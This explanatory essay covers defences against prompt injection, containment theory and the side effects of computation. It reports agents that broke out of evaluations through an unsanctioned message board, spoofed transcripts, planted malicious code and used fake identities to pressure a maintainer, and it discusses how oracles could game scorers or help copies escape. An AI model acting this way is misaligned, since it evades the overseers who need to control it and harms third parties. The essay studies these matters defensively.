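One answer is to label data by its origin. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the usual scheme, in which data is either trusted or untrusted and anything derived from both counts as untrusted. Applied directly to a language model, this scheme soon blocks everything, because once the model has read one untrusted email, all its later calls derive partly from that email and so count as untrusted.

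CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids this by using two models, an idea Simon Willison proposed in 2023. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on the system, explains how it works. Suppose a user asks an agent to send the notes of Tuesday's meeting to Bob, whose address is in the notes.

1. A planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that finds the notes, extracts Bob's address and sends the email.
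2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the notes and picks out the address.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, stores the address as a variable and makes the calls.

A sentence planted in the notes can't add a step to the program, because the planning model never reads the notes, but it can still change the address the notes are sent to. The interpreter therefore records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks these records before every call. If the planted sentence replaced Bob's address with a stranger's, the interpreter would not send the notes, because the stranger isn't among their permitted readers.

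Designers still have to choose how strict the check is. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) compares rules built from two conditions. The first is that the decision to make the call was based only on trusted data. The second is that every recipient is allowed to have the data and that an outgoing message contains no untrusted link. A permissive rule requires either condition, and a restrictive rule requires both. If the user asks the agent to send a confidential report to an outside lawyer, the permissive rule allows it because the user made the decision, but the restrictive rule blocks it. The permissive rule also allows the call if a planted email gets the agent to forward the report to a colleague who is entitled to read it.

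Researchers measure the loss in task performance on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks that includes injection attacks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks with "comparable task performance". *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss "comparatively modest" and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at writing plans. The loss should fall mainly on tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads. If the user writes "do whatever is on the list in Anna's email", the planning model can't plan the steps because it isn't allowed to see the list. People who delegate this way will lose more performance than a benchmark average suggests.

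Later systems take more of the sequence into account. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a formal language for rules about order, so that software can check a plan before running it. For example, a rule might forbid sending anything outside the company after the agent has opened a personnel file. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a system called GAAP keeps a history of what an agent has disclosed across tasks, because two disclosures that are harmless separately can be harmful together. The survey also covers methods that look for another way to finish a task when a rule blocks the current one.

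All of this protects users against other people's text. CaMeL treats the plan as trusted because it comes from the user's request, so it offers much less protection if the planning model itself chooses a harmful way to do what the user asked.

### Two incidents in July 2026

In July 2026, agents in two separate evaluations of hacking ability went far beyond their tasks. In one, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An inquiry by the evaluation group METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* adds that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that 700 agents took part in the attack.

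The agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how the evaluation computed their scores. Turner had objected to counterfactual oracles on similar grounds, since the scorer is a machine in the same world as the system it scores. But the evidence about motive comes largely from the agents' own transcripts, and 7% of those the investigators examined were spoofed. Spoofed transcripts are also a risk for any company that plans to let its agents act first and read the records later.

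The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the other evaluation. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* counts 19 unsanctioned actions by two models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to press its maintainer to approve the code. AISI knows of no real-world harm. The maintainer's role was like that of a person who approves tool calls, but the maintainer had never agreed to take part in the test.

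The two incidents are evidence about different things, because some of the limits failed and others were never there.

| Limit | Evaluation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of the agents from one another | OpenAI | In place, and failed |
| Restricted internet access | AISI | Absent by design |
| Some of the safety filters | AISI | Switched off by design |
| Instructions against social engineering | AISI | Absent, because the testers thought them unnecessary |
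| The models' own training | AISI | Relied on, and failed |
| Monitoring of outgoing data | AISI | Worked, but only after agents had acted |

The break-in at Hugging Face is evidence that isolation can fail when many capable agents work together to get past it. AISI's incident didn't test isolation, since the agents had access to the open internet, but it shows what these models did in unusual circumstances when little except their training restrained them. Cyber Daily quotes AISI as saying that it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed instructions against social engineering. AISI had also mistakenly set tasks with no apparent solution, which it thought pushed the models towards more transgressive attempts.

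*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published by AISI in October, examines why Mythos 5 pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on. If the maintainer had approved the malicious code, people who installed the project could have run it on their computers, much as the build server runs whatever tests the coding agent writes.

### Failing the task

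When a task has no permitted solution, an agent can either report failure or find a solution that isn't permitted. According to *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026), the draft code of conduct that Microsoft published for its own models on 14 September 2026 requires a model to fail its task if success would meaningfully violate the code. Hennis points out that a model that refuses to finish a job may be working as designed, and that a company's support staff should know this before its users find out.

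The draft also says that web pages, files and tool outputs carry no authority by default. CaMeL enforces much the same principle in software, whereas Microsoft asks the model to follow it. Software enforcement works whatever the model's aims are, but it covers only the calls and data that somebody thought to write rules for. A model trained to follow the principle can apply it to cases nobody foresaw, provided that the training worked. Developers can't assume that it did, since Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned attack despite its alignment training.

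Ordinary training can work against such a rule. Suppose an agent earns 1 for a task that looks finished, 0 for admitting failure and −c when the scorer catches it breaking a rule, which happens with probability q. When the task has no permitted solution, breaking a rule earns (1 − q) − qc on average. This is worse than admitting failure only if

q > 1 / (1 + c)

With a penalty of 1, the scorer has to catch more than half of all violations, and with a penalty of 9, more than 10%. Developers could also reward honest reports of failure, but if the reward is too high, the agent would earn more by giving up on hard tasks.

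The rule has not yet been tested. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Microsoft isn't yet using the draft in training and plans a revised version towards the end of 2026, to guide its models from 2027. The company cited the recent hacking incidents as a reason for urgency. But the code covers only Microsoft's own MAI models, not other firms' models that Microsoft hosts, so it would not have applied to the agents in either incident.

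Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, notes that any AI system to which a model delegates work must operate under at least the same limits as the model. This clause doesn't cover the build server in the invoice example, which is not an AI system. Under the draft, a model is also expected to tell people about operations with lasting effects before it runs them. To comply, the coding agent would have to recognise that editing a test file is such an operation.

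## Computation as an action in its own right

Permission rules, short lists and hidden answers all apply to a system's output. By the time any of them takes effect, the system has already run on a machine, and the computation itself has effects.

### Agents outside the world and inside it

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) illustrate the textbook agent with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He observes the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, and his brain is not part of the game. Emmy, by contrast, is part of the world she is trying to change. Her brain is made of the same kind of stuff as everything else, other things can alter it, and it is too small to hold a detailed model of the world. Demski and Garrabrant call an agent like Emmy embedded. Such an agent has no well-defined input and output channels.

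The standard mathematical version of Alexei is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent that considers every computable environment it might be in. Orseau and Ring point out in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) that a real agent built to this standard would compute forever and never act. They move the agent into its environment in two steps. In the first, the environment can read and rewrite the agent's program and memory, but a separate, unlimited machine still does the agent's computing. In the second, the environment does the computing too. The agent's program is then part of the state of the world, and the boundary around it can blur as soon as that state starts to change. So an embedded agent "necessarily affects its environment" whenever it computes anything.

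Embedding also weakens some safety proofs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that if AIXI's world contains another AIXI, the true environment is not among those AIXI considers, so theorems that assume otherwise no longer apply. Cohen and colleagues' proof for the sealed room similarly assumes that the agent's set of models includes the true one.

### What happens before the answer

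Suppose the profit oracle works for an hour before it prints a 6. During that hour it draws power, warms the room and occupies processors and memory that other programs could have used, and the market moves. The machine gives off physical signals that depend partly on what it is computing, and someone with the right equipment may learn something from them. Its logs and electricity bill remain as records, and an erasure event that hides the answer does not hide the bill. If the power use triples just before a forecast, an outsider might guess that something unusual is happening and trade on the guess.

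For most programs, the side effects of computation are trivial. They become a safety problem if planning or training favours a computation because of its side effects, or if a side effect is serious in itself.

### The value of a computation

Russell and Subramanian (1995) note that choosing an action takes computation and computation takes time, so no agent can be perfectly rational in a non-trivial environment. An agent therefore has to decide how much to compute before acting. In 1991 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald defined the value of a computation to guide this decision. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines its version as the expected improvement in the agent's decision if it does the computation and then chooses any further computations optimally, minus a penalty for all of that computing. The agent acts once no further computation has a positive value.

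*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with three options. Option A is worth −1.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, option B is worth 0.25 or 1.75 with equal probability, and the third has a known value, set to 0 here. One computation reveals the value of A and another reveals the value of B, and each reduces the final payoff by 0.2.

| What the agent does | Expected value of its choice | Expected cost | Gain over acting at once |
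|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once, choosing B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Works out A, then acts | 1.25 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Works out B, then acts | 1 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Works out B, then A if B is poor | 1.3125 | 0.3 | 0.0125 |

Working out A's value is worthwhile because half the time it turns out to be 1.5, and the agent switches to A. Working out B's value and then acting is a waste, because the agent chooses B even if it is worth only 0.25, which still beats the alternatives. Working out B's value becomes slightly worthwhile if the agent goes on to work out A's whenever B's is low, which is why the definition includes later computations.

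Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy's expected number of computations is at most the value of knowing everything divided by the utility subtracted for each computation. In this example, knowing everything would add 0.3125, so the limit is about 1.6 computations.

All this assumes that computations "have no external effects", as *Learning to select computations* states. Suppose that working out B disturbs the machine that calculates the agent's reward, and this raises the reward by 0.3. Working out B before acting then gains 0.1, which is more than working out A gains, although the agent learns nothing it can use. If the agent could repeat the computation and collect the 0.3 each time, it would never stop, and the limit of 1.6 would no longer hold.

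The agent would then be choosing its computations for their effects on the world, as an oracle might choose its answers. A language model that decides how long to reason before answering already makes a limited choice about its computation. This does not suggest that it gains from side effects, but a reward for results would not distinguish a computation that found a good answer from one that disturbed the scorer.

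### Circuits that used effects nobody had planned

Two experiments with electronic circuits show that a search can find such effects without any understanding of them. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. He used a chip that software can rewire, and restricted the circuit to 100 of its cells, with no clock and no outside components. The search worked like this:

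1. A program generated 50 random configurations of the cells, each described by 1,800 bits.
2. It loaded each one onto the real chip, played it both tones and scored how much its average output voltage differed between them.
3. It kept the best configuration and bred 49 new ones, mostly from high scorers, with a few random changes.
4. It repeated steps 2 and 3 for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks.

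None of the original 50 circuits could do the task. By about generation 4,100 the best circuit had no visible faults. Thompson found that it used only 32 cells, and that some cells mattered even though no connected path led from them to the output. When he held one of these cells at a constant value, the circuit worked much worse. He thought these cells probably affected the rest of the circuit through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

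The circuit also depended on its surroundings. It worked over the 10-degree range of temperatures that occurred during the search, but made errors when Thompson put a 60-watt bulb near the chip or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he moved the configuration to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another 100 generations of search restored perfect performance.

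In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell describe a search for an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal, built from ten transistors. Half of the 20 runs succeeded. In some others, circuits scored well without oscillating, because the score rewarded a strong output even if it was noise. These circuits used tracks on the circuit board as an aerial to pick up radio signals from nearby computers, then amplified them. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. In earlier experiments, some circuits worked only while the oscilloscope measuring them was plugged in, because current flowed through it to earth.

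Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because a simulation contains only the interactions its programmer put in. For the same reason, a developer who tests an oracle in a simulated box can't find a leak the simulation leaves out.

The experiments are weaker evidence about ordinary AI systems. Both searches scored the physical behaviour of circuits without the constraints engineers normally impose, such as a clock. Digital computers use those constraints to suppress stray effects. Gradient descent calculates its updates as if the arithmetic were ideal, so a physical quirk can influence training only by changing the numbers. The radio was also an unplanned input rather than an unplanned output, though such an input could still matter to a boxed system, for example by revealing whether it is running on a test machine.

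### Minds inside the computation

Computation can matter even when its effects stay inside the machine. Heitzig's method for choosing a set of forecasts needs an estimate of how the founder would react to each possible answer. Suppose an oracle made these estimates by simulating her in detail, once for every whole percentage from 0 to 100. If such detailed simulations could have experiences, the oracle would have created 101 copies of her, told many of them that their companies would probably fail, and then deleted them all.

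In his 2014 book, Bostrom calls this kind of harm mind crime. His examples include an AI that creates vast numbers of conscious simulations to study human psychology and destroys them once it has the information. The harm would be the same whether the oracle's forecast was good, bad or never published, so neither erasing the forecast nor checking it would prevent the harm.

Philosophers disagree about whether a simulation can have experiences, and the concern would not arise if it can't. Even if it can, most predictions of people probably don't involve simulating a person, just as an insurer can predict how many drivers will crash without modelling any driver's thoughts. The concern grows with the detail of the prediction, and Dai's proposal to predict three months of researchers' posts requires much more detail than a profit forecast does.

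### When others predict the answer

A system can also have influence through what others expect it to compute. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects you to take that box and leave a second one containing a thousand dollars. Your choice can't cause what the predictor did earlier, but people who leave the thousand usually find the million. Demski and Garrabrant include trustworthy predictions of an agent and copies of the agent among the open problems of embedded agency.

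Erasing a counterfactual oracle's answer does not remove its influence if someone gets the same answer from a copy and publishes it. Suppose a trader has a copy of the profit oracle. Whenever an erasure hides the official answer o, the trader runs the copy on the same question, gets the same number and publishes it. The profit after an erasure is then 4.2 + 0.6o again, and the only accurate answer is 10.5. If the trader does this after half of all erasures, the expected profit after an erasure is 5.1 + 0.3o, and the accurate answer is about 7.3.

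The official answer stayed in the box in both cases. It did not cause the trader's number, but the same program produced both numbers. A similar link allows oracles that reason alike to cooperate on hidden messages. Keeping the oracle's weights secret would prevent exact copies, but a rival could still train an approximate copy on the oracle's published answers.

### What containment theory proves

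Containment researchers try to find out whether people can confine an AI securely enough to study it. The 2016 paper *The AGI Containment Problem*, by Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, is about building a container in which developers could safely test a system whose aims and abilities they don't yet know. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues credit it with setting out the trade-offs of different mechanisms, including that the most secure container could make the AI useless.

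Alfonseca and colleagues argue that total containment is impossible in principle. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm, and otherwise lets it act. Such a strategy needs a program that can tell whether a machine will do harm. Their proof that no such program exists goes as follows:

1. Suppose a checker always decides correctly whether a given program, run on a given input, will harm people.
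2. Take any program T and any input, and write a new program that first runs T on that input and then does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if T eventually finishes, and otherwise never gets to the harmful part.
4. The checker could therefore tell us whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved that no program can do that in every case, so the checker can't exist.

"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" assumes that a superintelligence could run any program on any input, and concludes that no algorithm can solve the containment problem in general.

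The proof shows that no checker can be right about every program, but a particular system may still be possible to check. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. CSER adds that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, but doesn't claim that complex systems will be easy to predict in practice.

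Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that, at best, a checker will have some positive error rate. But the theorem allows a checker to make all its errors in the safe direction, by blocking every program that it can't show to be harmless. Such a checker would also block some harmless programs, perhaps including the useful ones.

Their example of the difficulty has since been settled in one specific case. A busy beaver is the machine that writes the most symbols before stopping, among all simple machines of a given size. When they wrote, nobody knew whether the best five-state machine then known, which runs for 47,176,870 steps, was the busy beaver for its size. In 2024 an online collaboration proved that it was, though no general method can identify busy beavers of every size.

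Step 2 of the proof assumes that running T is harmless in itself, because a Turing machine is isolated from the outside world. The theorem therefore applies to an idealised machine like Alexei, whose computing has no side effects, and doesn't cover effects such as heat or simulated minds.

### Fixed computation budgets

One way to avoid the theorem is to ensure that the system always stops. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, point out that an ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of computing for each input. If inputs are L bits long, somebody could in principle check all 2^L of them. At one second per input, this would take 12 days for 20-bit inputs and about 35,000 years for 40-bit inputs. Melo and colleagues therefore prefer to run a judging program on each output as it appears and replace any bad output with a harmless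 one.

When developers turn a language model into an agent by running the network in a loop, it is no longer guaranteed to stop unless a counter ends the run after a fixed number of steps. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that such a check covers only one fixed system. No algorithm can tell, for every system, whether a safety property will survive the system's next change to its own program. This result is also about systems in general, and developers could forbid such changes or repeat the check after each one. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a system that has stopped changing can remain certified, but no longer counts it as general.

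A budget also limits side effects, because a machine that runs for an hour can use only an hour's power. With a budget of ten repetitions, the agent that earned 0.1 each time it repeated a computation could earn at most 1, instead of repeating it forever. A tight enough budget would rule out detailed simulations of people, although nobody knows how much computation simulating a mind requires.

Budgets don't control what the system does with the steps it has. Thompson's circuit relied on unplanned physical effects while using only 32 cells. Melo and colleagues' judging program doesn't control this either, because it examines an output only after the computation that produced it has finished.

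The counter also doesn't include work done elsewhere. A coding agent with a budget of 1,000 steps might use one step to start a month-long program on another server. A budget makes this more attractive, because outside computing is more useful to an agent that has little of its own. Software isolation can block the obvious routes, such as a network connection, but the agent can still ask a person to run something.

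### The computation in the causal diagram

Designers can also add the computation to the causal influence diagram, where the usual diagram shows only the answer:

question → computation → answer → readers' decisions → profit → reward

computation → power use and signals → scoring machine → reward

By Everitt and colleagues' criterion, the lower path in the diagram means that the system can have a control incentive over the scoring machine. Rewarding the oracle only in erasure events doesn't remove that incentive, because it cuts only the path through the readers. In a comment under his forum post *Epiphenomenal Oracles Ignore Holes in the Box*, SilentCal (2018) makes the same point: the counterfactual oracle's reward doesn't constrain how it arrives at its answer. Designers can cut the lower path by moving the scoring machine to a separate site or by treating the machine's state as delicate.

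This works only for arrows that somebody thought to draw. Before his experiment, Thompson would have had no reason to draw an arrow from an unconnected cell to the output. The diagram also wouldn't reveal the risk that simulated minds suffer, because their suffering need not lie on any path to the reward. In that case, the system would have no incentive to cause or avoid it.

Copies of the system raise a more basic problem. To test for a control incentive, a designer considers what would happen if the system gave a different answer. But if a fixed program produces the answer, a different answer would require a different program, and the trader's copy would then give a different answer too. The designer can draw the program as a node with arrows to both answers, but still has to decide whether to vary one answer or the program behind both.

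The same difficulty arises inside an agent that reasons about itself. Suppose an oracle knows its own program well enough to be certain that it will answer 6. The probability that it answers 7 is then zero, so its expected score given that it answers 7 is 0/0, which is undefined. Demski and Garrabrant describe a worse version, in which an agent chooses between $5 and $10 by searching for proofs about what each choice would bring. With enough time to search, it proves that taking the $10 would earn nothing, so it takes the $5. The proof is valid, because the agent never takes the $10 and a false premise implies anything, so searching longer doesn't correct the mistake.

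SilentCal proposes removing the causal effects of the system's computing from its own model of the world, instead of from the world itself. The oracle would be certain that its computing affects neither the world it observes nor its own internal state. It would value writing correct answers for their own sake. If it stumbled on a way to run a calculation on thousands of outside computers, and the result appeared among its inputs, it would have to attribute the result to something other than its own computing. It would therefore have no reason to try the method again.

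Such a belief would be disastrous for an agent that moves around the world, which could drop an anvil on its own hardware without expecting harm. An oracle has few opportunities to do that. But SilentCal expects a capable oracle to conclude that a machine just like it exists in the world, and the oracle might then help that machine escape by doing what the machine ought to do. The proposal relies on the oracle considering only the causal effects of its choices, and the oracle believes there are none. It also doesn't prevent self-fulfilling answers, which need a separate remedy.

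SilentCal also says that designers can't build the belief into a system that learns by trying things at random and repeating whatever gets results. Such a system can come to use a side effect without representing it, as the evolved circuits did. Reinforcement learning, which developers now use to train most leading language models, works similarly.
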